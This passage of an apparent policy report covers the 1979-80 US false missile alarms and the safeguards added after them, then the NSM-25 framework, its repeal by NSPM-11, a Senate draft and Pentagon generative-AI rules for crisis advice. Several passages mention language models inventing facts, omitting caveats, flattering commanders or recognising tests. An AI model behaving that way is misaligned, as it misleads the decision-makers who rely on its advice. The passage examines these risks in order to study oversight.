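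The other technical changes affected how NORAD sent messages to the other posts. New software tracked each outgoing message as it was prepared and checked that it matched the information NORAD had received. A new display showed NORAD's officers what they were sending, which they previously had no way to know. NORAD also replaced the line test with an ordinary message that contained no missile counts, so that if a chip corrupted the message, it would no longer look like an attack.

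The government also changed its procedures. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. After the change, the officer first had to compare NORAD's message with the data arriving directly from the sensors under most conditions. Budura (1980) adds in *3/6 June False Indications* that the Joint Chiefs redefined the warning conferences after the second June alarm. Some of the rules remain secret. The government withheld a key passage about them when it declassified the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980) in January 2025.

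| Safeguard | Fault it answered | Did it exist before November 1979? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test centre | Test data reached live screens | No; NORAD had asked for a separate test computer |
| Check of each outgoing message against its input | A chip altered numbers after the analysis was complete | Existing checks were insufficient |
| Display of outgoing messages at NORAD | NORAD could not see what other posts were receiving | No |
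| Line test without missile counts | A small fault turned "no missiles" into an attack | No |
| Comparison with direct sensor data before alerting bombers | Crews started engines because of one processed message | The data were available, but SAC did not have to wait for them |
| Permanent voice line between command posts | Posts saw different numbers | No; staff used a temporary one in the March 1980 test |
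| Graded conferences | Leaders might have to decide on uncertain data | Yes; revised in June 1980 |
| Two kinds of sensor | A natural event or falling object could fool one kind | Yes, for many years |

Graded conferences and independent sensors, the two safeguards that did most to contain the false alarms, were already in place when the alarms occurred. Most of the safeguards added afterward dealt with the computers and communication lines between the sensors and the officers.

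GAO told Congress in 1985 that NORAD had addressed the earlier faults but that false reports continued. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures after 1980 had not triggered alert measures. This is modest evidence that the new procedures contained errors better than the old ones, though better equipment or luck could also explain why there were fewer alerts.

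### What a second sensor adds

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that two sensors each give 10 false alarms a year, that each alarm lasts 10 minutes, and that the alarms are independent. Two alarms overlap if they start within 10 minutes of each other, so each alarm from the first sensor has a 20-minute window in which an alarm from the second could start and overlap with it. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the expected number of overlaps is 10 × 10 × 20 ÷ 525,600, or about 0.004 a year. Both sensors would therefore give false alarms at the same time about once in 260 years.

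Suppose that one false alarm in a hundred has a cause that affects both sensors. Ten false alarms a year would then produce 0.1 joint alarms a year, or one every ten years, which is about 26 times as often as without shared causes. If every false alarm had a shared cause, the second sensor would confirm all ten each year and add no protection.

Requiring confirmation also increases the chance of missing a real launch. If two sensors each detect 95% of real launches, independently of each other, both will detect only about 90%. A rule that ignored every unconfirmed warning would therefore miss about 10% of real launches instead of 5%. That is one reason to let a single sensor trigger minor, reversible steps, such as starting engines, and to require more evidence for irreversible ones.

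The warning system needed separate data paths as well as separate sensors to provide independent checks. In November 1979, false data appeared on a display that was supposed to combine readings from several kinds of sensor, so the sensors seemed to agree. Officers could tell that they did not because some sensor data also reached them directly. If all the data had passed through the same computer, a second kind of sensor would have helped little.

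### Can safeguards cause accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and where failures spread before people can stop them. A backup or safety device may make such a system worse, because it adds parts that can fail and connections that nobody fully understands. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this argument to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Sagan has also warned that people may take less care when they believe someone else is checking.

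The American alarms support this criticism more than the failure of a cheap chip would suggest, because in each case an activity intended to make the system more reliable produced or prolonged an alarm. The November alarm came from a test of the computers. The June alarms involved a message meant to confirm that the lines worked, and the alarm of 6 June came from an attempt to find the fault. An aircraft took off as a result of the conference that was meant to end the first June incident.

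According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan also thinks that officials learned too little, blaming a faulty chip or a person's mistake with a tape instead of the design of the command system. The outcome could have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, or if a political crisis had made officers more willing to believe their screens.

In a memo to Carter, Odom and colleagues credited redundant warning paths and human judgement with stopping the November error before it could spread. After the June alarms, Brown (1980) went further in *False Missile Alerts*, expressing confidence that human safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever its source. Hart and Goldwater also saw no sign that the June incidents had brought the country close to nuclear war. But in 1985 GAO, Congress's auditor, said that American forces had come uncomfortably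 close to reacting prematurely.

Brown was right about what stopped these alarms, but a few successes cannot support a promise that every future alarm will be stopped. The criticism also doesn't show that governments should remove their backups. Without a line test, a broken connection might go unnoticed until an attack, so NORAD kept the test but changed it to no longer resemble an attack warning. Governments should examine what each added check could itself set off, and whether it could fail for the same reason as the thing it checks.

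Repeated false alarms may also lead people to dismiss a real one. Brown raised this danger with Carter in the Department of Defense memo of 7 June. The controllers were still somewhat confused after rejecting the false data, and Hart and Goldwater doubted whether they could have handled a real attack that began with similar errors.

### What carries over to written advice

A missile launch produces heat and a radar echo, so two different kinds of sensor can detect it. No sensor measures whether a government intends to attack, so an official cannot use one to check a language model's claim that an opponent is bluffing. A second model is a poor substitute for a second sensor if it tends to make the same errors as the first model.

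Officials can still check the facts on which such a judgement rests. SAC's rule of comparing the processed message with data direct from the sensors would work well here. If a summary states that a brigade has left its base, officials can compare it with the satellite image or the original report. Before a commander moves forces because of a summary, someone who had no part in writing it should read the reports it is based on. This would catch an invented troop movement, but not a bad inference from real ones.

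NORAD's check on outgoing messages applies only partly to language models. Software can compare every number in a briefing with the number in its source, but it cannot reliably determine whether two differently worded judgements mean the same thing. NORAD's new display suggests a simpler remedy, which is to let the analyst who wrote the original assessment see the version that the leader will receive. The analyst is most likely to notice if a word such as "possibly" has been dropped.

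The separate test centre is a close precedent for handling the realistic cables written for crisis tests of language models. If these cables entered a real intelligence database, a model searching it could cite an invented mobilisation as a fact. Agencies would need to keep test documents on separate systems and mark them so clearly that a copied paragraph could not pass as real.

Graded conferences are harder to adapt to language models. Officials convene them when something alarming appears on a screen, but a summary that omits a troop movement would not trigger one. To catch such omissions, reviewers would have to check a sample of ordinary papers against their sources, as well as the alarming ones. They would also need to count the errors. NORAD did not count its computer and communications faults until June 1980, although its officials thought that two or three occurred each year.

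Bad written advice may also be harder to recognise than the June alarms were. Officers doubted the June data partly because the numbers kept changing and differed between posts. A fluent paragraph is more like the November test scenario, which made sense as an attack, and every recipient sees the same words. The alarm off Oregon was shown to be false when the predicted moment of impact passed and nothing landed. Waiting does not test advice about an opponent's intentions in the same way, because a government that acts on a mistaken view may provoke the hostility it expected and then take that hostility as proof that the advice was right.

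Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the job of deciding whether the country was under attack separate from the job of responding. The same division would make sense for staff papers, because if one model writes both the assessment and the options, a mistaken assumption in the assessment can affect every option. Different people should at least review the assessment before anyone uses it to generate options. Staff usually have more time for this than the duty officers had in 1979, since much written advice takes hours or days to prepare.

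## What did the 2024 US memorandum on AI require, and what replaced it?

On 24 October 2024, President Biden issued two documents setting rules for AI across US national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), known as NSM-25, set the policy, and the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) turned part of it into instructions. President Trump cancelled both on 5 June 2026 and ordered officials to write replacements. By early December, none of those replacements appeared to be public.

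### Which uses the 2024 rules covered

Much of NSM-25 is about keeping the United States ahead in AI, through visas for engineers, permits for data centres and protection of AI companies from spies. Section 4.2 covers agencies' own use of AI. It lists nine kinds of risk, including several that threaten crisis advice: operators may not understand a system's limits or may rely on it too much, and poor output may undermine the integrity of decisions.

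The Framework applied to AI inside a "national security system", which broadly means a government computer system for intelligence, military command or classified information. But NSM-25's definition of covered agencies excluded the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council staff, who prepare papers for the president. The Framework therefore applied if a CIA analyst drafted a report with a model, but not if a White House aide then used the same model to condense the report into a page for the president.

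The Framework banned nine uses of AI. Six bans protected individuals. Agencies could not, for example, track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, or let AI make the final decision on an asylum claim. The other three concerned military and intelligence work. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained people in charge. They could not issue reports based solely on AI without warning readers of that fact, or remove the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear use.

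A larger group of "high-impact" uses was allowed but brought extra duties. A use was high-impact if the AI's output served as "a principal basis" for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, international norms, rights or safety. Agencies also had to presume a use was high-impact if AI controlled or significantly influenced one of seven listed activities, such as labelling a person a suspected terrorist or producing finished intelligence using only AI.

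It is unclear whether this definition covered ordinary staff work in a crisis. Suppose a model condenses 300 reports on troop movements into a page, an analyst corrects two sentences, and the page helps persuade a president to mobilise. The item on finished intelligence does not apply, because the analyst helped write the page, and none of the other six items covers advice to leaders. The use is then high-impact only if the agency judges that the page was a principal basis for the decision. An agency could usually argue that the president had also weighed other things. Work shared between a person and a model, probably the most common kind, was therefore the easiest to exclude from the definition.

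### Minimum practices, waivers and responsible officers

Agencies had until 22 April 2025 to begin following twelve minimum practices for high-impact uses. The first was a written assessment of the system's purpose, benefits and risks, which had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. The agency also had to judge whether the data behind the system were good enough. If it could not see a commercial model's training data, it had to get an adequate description of the data from the developer.

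An agency had to test a system in a realistic setting, and could not use it unless the test confirmed that it would perform as intended. Taken literally, this rule would have kept language models out of much crisis work because of the limits of crisis tests. A reviewer who had not helped develop the system was also supposed to evaluate it, but only "to the extent practicable".

Agencies had to teach operators how the system was likely to fail, guard against automation bias, make clear which person was accountable, and give staff a way to report unsafe or prohibited use. They also had to keep testing the system after deployment and show operators the results. An officer would then have learned if a model had begun to drop qualifying words from summaries, as long as the tests checked for this.

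The White House's 2024 Framework let an agency's Chief AI Officer waive any of the minimum practices for a specific system for up to a year, and renew the waiver. The officer had to find in writing that the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer could not delegate this power, and had to report each waiver to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days. The Framework did not provide for waivers of the nine bans.

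A safety practice is likely to impede critical operations during a crisis, so the waiver was most available when the practice mattered most. Three days is also a long time in a crisis. But the officer had to record their name and a reason for the decision, which at least gave later investigators a starting point.

Most of the system depended on the Chief AI Officer, who granted waivers, chaired the agency's AI Governance Board, kept a yearly inventory of high-impact uses for the national security adviser, and oversaw compliance. The same officer also had to remove barriers to AI and promote its benefits inside the agency and to the public, which created a conflict of interest. Separate privacy and civil liberties officials, who reported directly to the agency's head or deputy, partly offset this conflict, but their main expertise was in rights, not the quality of intelligence analysis.

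### What agencies carried out before the repeal

Only the earliest deadlines fell before Trump took office on 20 January 2025. Agencies needed a Chief AI Officer and a board by 23 December 2024. Departments' own guidance and the minimum practices were due in April 2025, and the first detailed progress reports to the president were due in July. The new administration later described the policy as a burden.

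NSM-25 called for departments to publish their guidance where feasible, and the Framework called for a yearly public count of waivers. But there seems to be no public account of how many high-impact uses agencies listed, how many waivers they granted, or whether any agency turned down a system because of the rules. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Framework worked well, worked badly or was mostly ignored.

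The memorandum was formally still in force when the CIA produced its AI-written report and when Central Command used Claude against Iran. Because no person was involved in writing the CIA's report, the agency had to warn its readers and follow the minimum practices. The agency has disclosed that the report exists, which is more than it usually does, but that alone does not show that it met either requirement.

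### What NSPM-11 put in its place

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has four pillars and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for leaving the military dependent on single suppliers.

The first pillar, adoption, requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and give staff the most advanced models "without delay". Adaptation means fitting commercial and open-source products from many suppliers to agencies' work, and building systems internally where those products are unsuitable. Assurance requires agencies to ensure that systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that no supplier can switch them off. Accountability makes commanders and agency heads answerable for lawful use, and forbids the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

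The memorandum defines the four qualities it expects of a system. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one maintains its performance outside the conditions it was meant for. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor and correct it. These requirements make sense for software that guides a drone but fit advice less well, because an adviser is sometimes most useful when it tells a commander that the objective rests on a mistake. A model could repeat the commander's own view and still be perfectly steerable. An agency could include such candour in the performance it requires of a reliable system, but the memorandum does not oblige it to.

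| Subject | The 2024 Framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Nine, including three on casualty estimates, unmarked AI-only reports and nuclear decisions | Censorship, ideological bias, unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Uses that need extra checks | A definition of "high-impact" use and a list of seven activities | None named |
| Testing | Realistic test before high-impact use; no use without a good result | Required in general terms; methods to follow |
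| Overreliance on AI | Agencies must have a process to reduce it | Not mentioned |
| One-year exceptions | From a minimum practice | From the duty to end a disfavoured supplier's contract |
| Who is responsible | Agency heads, with a Chief AI Officer and board | Commanders, directors and agency heads |
| Reports on agencies' use | Yearly inventory; public count of waivers | Left to a later policy |
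| Supplier's power to disable a system | No comparable rule | Agencies must prevent it |

The phrase "human oversight" appears once in NSPM-11, in a complaint that competitors have little regard for it. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the replacement as keeping human accountability and the language of civil liberties but dropping the layers of review before deployment. For crisis advice, losing those reviews matters more than keeping the principle of accountability, because a commander can accept full responsibility for a decision and still have no way of knowing that a summary left out a troop movement.

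Section 3(f) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That phrase must include the Framework, which existed only to implement NSM-25. It is less clear whether it also includes the guidance that individual departments wrote under the 2024 rules. Section 3(e) requires departments to update their policies after the new government-wide guidance appears, which suggests that existing departmental rules stay in place until then. However, a department could cite section 3(f) to drop them sooner.

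### The missing replacements

The repeal took effect at once, but the documents meant to fill the gap were due three or four months later.

| Document | Due in 2026 | Was it meant to be public? |
|---|---|---|
| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | 3 September | Not stated |
| Revised Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons | 3 September | Not stated; the existing directive is public |
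| Annex on sensitive matters | 3 September | No, it is classified |
| Roadmap for computing power, including an AI test range | 3 September | Not stated |
| Training curriculum | 3 October | Not stated |
| Joint strategy for managing AI risks, with baseline security practices | 3 October | Yes, after White House review |
| Standard methods for testing AI | 3 October | Where appropriate, after White House review |

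None of these seems to have been published by early December 2026. Officials may have finished some of them, since one is secret and two only had to reach White House reviewers by the October deadline. But since June, officers without access to unpublished policy have had no government-wide rules to consult except NSPM-11 itself. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), also issued in June, reorganised responsibility for these systems, but it deals with cybersecurity and does not supply the missing rules.

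The governance policy may resemble what it replaces. NSPM-11 says the policy should match the rules for civilian agencies as closely as appropriate, and names a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) as the model. The OMB memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, is a Trump administration document, but it keeps a category of high-impact AI, minimum risk practices and a yearly inventory of uses. Much of the Framework will return if officials copy that structure. But they could decide that little of it is "appropriate" for secret work, in which case an agency that uses AI to process benefit claims will have stricter written duties than one that uses it to assess whether an enemy is about to attack.

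### How specialists read the change

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, contains separate assessments by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense. Horowitz sees more continuity than change. Both memoranda make humans responsible for military AI, which experts from both parties have long wanted, and the Pentagon already expected to revise its directive on autonomous weapons. Horowitz worries about implementation, because human accountability works only if the people who enforce it respect the limits that Congress and other institutions set, and he doubts that this White House does.

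Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, starts from the government's dependence on technology it neither built nor owns. Nguyen calls NSPM-11 an "assured intelligence" model, in which the government uses companies' systems but builds its own means of checking them. These include independent evaluation, standard tests, a test range and staff with the skill to run them. On this reading, NSPM-11 requires both speed and safeguards, and the government buys from several rivals so that no one company becomes a choke point. Buying from several companies protects supply, but it does not by itself mean that anyone compares their models' answers.

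Nguyen also describes a shift from voluntary testing by a civilian standards body to testing by the national security agencies. This is right about the general safety tests of new models, which NSM-25 assigned to the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department. But NSM-25 expressly left each agency to evaluate models for its own national security uses, so in-house testing predates NSPM-11. NSPM-11 adds a promise of common methods, and Nguyen concedes that the value of a standard depends on the means to verify it.

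The privacy group EPIC is much more critical. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), it objects that NSPM-11 directs agencies to respect rights without explaining how, whereas the Framework set out prohibited uses, high-impact uses and concrete practices. It also objects that parts of the text refer to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although the law also protects noncitizens in the United States. An advocacy group is more favourable in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* (Rocco), welcoming the updated military policies and the effort to hire technical staff.

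Horowitz and EPIC disagree less than it seems, because Horowitz is comparing principles and EPIC is comparing instructions. EPIC describes the instructions accurately, at least until the governance policy appears. EPIC is concerned about surveillance and discrimination, but its point also applies to crisis advice, where safeguards consist almost entirely of instructions to test systems, check claims against their sources, and tell readers who wrote the text.

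### Can a supplier's contract act as a safeguard?

When the government has no rule against a use, the company that makes the model can still prohibit it by contract. Anthropic tried this with the Pentagon. According to Nguyen, the dispute began when the company refused to drop its bans on using its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for "all lawful purposes". It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government can use to keep a company's products out of defence systems, and turned to other suppliers.

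Claude was used in the campaign against Iran despite President Trump's order in February to stop using Anthropic's products. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11. Anthropic and the government were still in a legal battle when NSPM-11 came out in June.

NSPM-11 made the government's position in the dispute general policy. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block the use of a system the military depends on, degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. An agency head can keep such a company for up to a year where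 national security requires it, but must report the exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The law firm Crowell, advising suppliers in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expects the four pillars to become contract requirements.

The rule against unapproved changes helps safety because an agency can repeat its tests before it approves a new version. But if the supplier finds a serious fault, it can report the fault but can no longer withdraw the model on its own authority, so staff may go on using the model until an official acts. NSPM-11 also leaves open what happens when a model refuses a request because of how its developer trained it. An agency could regard the refusal as a property of the product it chose to buy, or as a company preventing the use of a military system.

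Limits set by suppliers can take effect without waiting for Congress, and developers often know more than their customers about where a model fails. But voters do not choose a company's managers, a company can change its terms, and a commander needs to know that a tool will still work halfway through an operation. Nguyen asks whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should decide which uses are acceptable, and thinks Congress should.

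The dispute is only one test of whether such limits hold, and the courts had not settled it as of June. Still, it suggests that a contract can restrain a government only while the government needs that particular company. The Pentagon has eight suppliers on its classified networks, so it can replace one that refuses. The limit would last only if most of the suppliers insisted on it, or if it also existed in law. Horowitz points to a drawback for the United States, asking what it gains by losing one of the leading AI companies.

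Neither of Anthropic's two limits restricted the use of Claude for advice. If the Pentagon had accepted both, its staff could still have used Claude for intelligence assessments, battle simulations and blockade plans. To protect crisis decisions, a supplier would have needed different terms, such as a duty to tell users about known faults or a ban on deployment until the complete system had been tested.

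### The Senate committee's draft law

NSM-25 and NSPM-11 both state that they create no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and a president can easily cancel either. A statute would be harder to undo. Nguyen and Horowitz both suggest Congress could act through the yearly defence authorization bill, which sets policy for the armed forces.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the bill for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026, five days after NSPM-11. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a section on autonomous weapons and military AI that encourages the Pentagon to use both as much as possible, but within limits. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". To make that possible, the covered systems would need to

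- allow human operators to supervise them, and give those operators adequate monitoring data;
- include a way to intervene or stop the system, and a fail-safe that returns it to manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets;
- comply with international law, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The existing Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but has never clearly defined the phrase, and the list is an attempt to define it. The bill would also write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing. The Pentagon's office for operational testing would have to establish that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so it might not have enough staff to do this.

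Most of this concerns the use of force and would barely apply to written advice. A model that proposes a list of targets would probably have to leave a record of its data and reasoning, but one that summarises intelligence about an opponent's intentions probably would not, since it selects no targets. Being able to stop a system in time is vital for a weapon, but it does little good once a leader has read and believed a model's advice.

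The incident repository, which would track system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, may be the most useful provision for models that give advice. If staff recorded the invented facts and omitted caveats they caught in time, the Pentagon would have its first error rate from real work rather than from tests that a model may recognise. Its value depends on whether staff report mistakes that did no harm and whether the Pentagon counts a misleading paragraph as an incident.

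The section has support from both parties in the committee. It largely follows a bill that Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on 8 June. The Republican majority accepted it into the draft, along with parts of another Democratic bill. It is less specific than other Democratic proposals about domestic surveillance.

The bill as a whole has had more difficulty. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in July because of the war in Iran. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, under a rule that tied it to a disputed bill on voter identification. The full Senate had still not passed a version by mid-October, so Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the House's text with the committee's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.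 By 16 November, Republicans had only weeks left before a Democratic majority took over, according to Brest (2026) in *The GOP's national security lame-duck priorities*.

In early December there was no sign that the Senate had voted or that the two chambers had agreed on a text, so the committee's rules on military AI are not yet binding. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though the incoming majority could revive a section that began as a Democratic proposal.

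## Which rules bind US military staff who use generative AI?

A staff officer who uses a language model works mainly under the Pentagon's own policies, because the 2024 Framework is no longer in force and the Senate's rules are still a draft. The policies are fairly strict about where secret information may go, but give much less direction on whether anyone must check the model's answer or tell a commander where it came from.

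### The principles of 2020

In February 2020 the defence secretary adopted five ethical principles for AI. People must use judgement and remain responsible for what AI systems do. The department must try to limit unintended bias. Staff must understand the technology well enough to use it, and auditors must be able to examine its methods and data. Systems must have well-defined uses and pass tests for them. People must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

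The principles predate ChatGPT by almost three years. They suit a system with a fixed task, such as spotting vehicles in satellite images, better than a chatbot that will try to do whatever an officer types in. They ban no type of use and do not specify what an officer should check before passing on the chatbot's text or whose approval to seek.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 14 October 2026, reports that a May 2021 memorandum set six priorities for "Responsible AI", the department's term for its approach to safe and trustworthy systems. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks and assigned them to offices, not to individual users. The plan was meant partly to speed up the use of AI, since officials expected people to adopt it sooner if they trusted it. The August 2023 task force then examined language models in particular. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered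 the central AI office to bring all existing AI guidance, including any left from those years, into line with a newer strategy.

### What GenAI.mil allows

GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial language models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. The department planned to give access to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026. In September an official said that more than 2 million people had used the portal in one week, according to Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

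The portal's firmest rule limits what data staff may enter. All three products are cleared for "Impact Level 5", which covers sensitive information that is neither public nor classified. An officer may therefore use them to draft a logistics plan, but not to summarise a secret report on a submarine's position. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT was approved after months of security testing. Clearance means that the department trusts a product to hold the data, but it is no evidence that the product's advice is sound. A model could pass every security test and still describe a brigade that does not exist.

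Most crisis work involves classified information, so the officer would need a model on a classified network. Hegseth wants GenAI.mil to reach all classification levels, and the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with eight companies cover classified networks. Much less is public about the conditions for staff use of models on those networks.

AI may soon help to apply the data rule. In October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot programme that uses AI to manage classification, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). If the software classified a document too low, an officer could follow the rule and still put secret information into the wrong system.

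Officers may also use only products the department has approved. Officials had planned to add Claude to the portal, but the dispute with Anthropic over usage limits stopped them. Vincent's article reports that in late August a federal district judge ruled that the Pentagon's supply-chain label for the company was "illegal and baseless". But in October Anthropic asked a federal appeals court to rehear its challenge to the label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news article mainly about the audit.

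### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's strategy is a six-page memorandum of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. It orders the whole department to become an "AI-first" force and names seven lead projects, including GenAI.mil and Agent Network. Agent Network is closer to crisis advice than the other six because it will develop AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) for uses that include campaign planning and decision support.

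"Responsible AI" had mostly described how the department itself should build, test and use AI. Hegseth's section on Responsible AI instead limits what suppliers may restrict. Models must not have ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, or usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. The department had until 8 July to start writing "any lawful use" into its contracts for AI services.

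The strategy does not repeal the 2020 principles, and in October GAO still described Responsible AI as the way the department carries them out. On paper, an officer therefore works under both meanings. They rarely conflict outright, because a model can be both well tested and free of a supplier's limits. But checking a contract for three words is far easier than establishing that a model gives reliable advice, so the department will probably meet the contract requirement first.

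Hegseth also made "model objectivity" a main criterion for buying AI and asked for benchmarks by 9 April. These could help with crisis advice if they measured whether a model changes its assessment to please the person asking. But the strategy mentions objectivity only in connection with ideology, so the benchmarks may not measure this.

Other parts of the strategy reduce the time and authority available for checks. The department must be able to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. Anyone who wants to repeat a crisis test after each update would have to finish within that time, but ChatGPT's security testing alone took several months. Hegseth openly accepts the risk, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". His argument has some merit, because newer models usually make fewer mistakes than the ones offices would use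 while they wait. But it applies better to drafting travel orders than to crisis advice, where one bad answer could do more harm than months of slower work.

A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute, including the ethical principles and nearly every other Pentagon rule on AI. Hegseth listed testing and evaluation among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Under the 2024 Framework, an official who waived a safeguard had to record the reason and report the waiver within three days, but the strategy does not require the board to do either.

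Budget incentives also encourage AI use. The central AI office must measure how much people use each system, and funding decisions will depend partly on those figures. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

The armed services have followed with their own strategies. The Department of the Navy wants an "AI-first" fleet and "faster, better decisions". In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Secretary Troy Meink tells leaders to dismantle barriers and calls success "not optional". Both documents set goals for leaders, and neither explains how to check an AI-generated summary. Services and commands can also write rules for their own users, so two officers using the same model may have different duties.

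In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, published by the National Defense University, Annett and Giordano say they think this push changes who holds authority over decisions, not only which office software staff use. The Pentagon's rules hardly address that possibility, because they treat an officer as the author of whatever he or she hands in.

### Who is supposed to write the missing rules?

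By February 2026 the department had reported 378 uses of AI. Officials told the auditors that the real number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. Even a complete count would be a poor guide to how staff use AI to prepare advice, because GenAI.mil could be a single entry, however many different questions its 2 million users ask.

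The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issues guidance for the whole department and provides services such as training. The components, meaning the armed services, defence agencies and commands, put the guidance into practice and find the people to do it. CDAO's Responsible AI Division handles testing and monitoring, and must also streamline rules that slow adoption. A separate policy branch compares particular uses of AI with existing policy to find gaps.

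In August 2025 the department moved CDAO down a level, from reporting to the deputy secretary to reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering. The under secretary also oversees the Barrier Removal Board, so the same official is now responsible for both the office that writes AI safeguards and the board that can waive them.

Giving the components this much responsibility makes sense, because a component such as the Navy knows better than a central office how its staff use a model. But the components also need a way to share what they learn. Their permanent forum, the Responsible AI Working Council, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components said that they had run into problems during the gap that collaboration would have eased. The timing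 was bad because agencies had to begin following the 2024 Framework's minimum practices by April 2025. The council now meets again but has no charter, and GAO warns that it could lapse again.

CDAO is also understaffed. A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an AI ethicist. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that only three were filled in February 2026, and that officials did not expect to fill the rest while the office was being restructured. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were still unfinished.

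The auditors also surveyed ten components between June and August 2025 and asked each about one use of AI. EconoTimes gives the results.

| Answer about the selected use of AI | Components out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Had set up an oversight body in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Had taken steps to set up oversight activities | 7 |
| Expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs | 7 |
| Had identified operational risks | 6 |
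| Had no requirements that matched the Responsible AI priorities | 4 |

GAO acknowledges that ten cases out of at least 378 cannot represent the department. The ten included systems such as automatic target recognition, and the answers predate both GenAI.mil and Hegseth's strategy. Still, respondents for four of the ten said they had not identified operational risks for the system.

A Marine Corps respondent reported that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where staff would do most of their work in a crisis. An Air Force respondent complained that suppliers reveal too little about the data and algorithms behind their models, which makes the 2020 principle on auditing hard to follow.

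GAO recommended that CDAO define the council's duties and how often it meets, and deal with the staff shortage. The department agreed to both by email. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations on AI. In one of these, GAO had asked for a timeline for defining and identifying the AI workforce. The department partly agreed, planned to have codes for the relevant jobs by September 2026, and said it needed more money to finish. All of these measures would help the people who write rules, but officers who use generative AI would notice no difference until those people had written some.

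### Code has rules that advice lacks

The department has written precise rules for programmers who use AI. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes the AI section of a software instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Programmers must treat code from a model as "unverified input" and put it through the same reviews and security tests as human-written code. A human must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security. Teams must record the models and versions they used, and nobody may enter non-public code into a tool that the department has not approved. Programmers remain fully accountable for the result.

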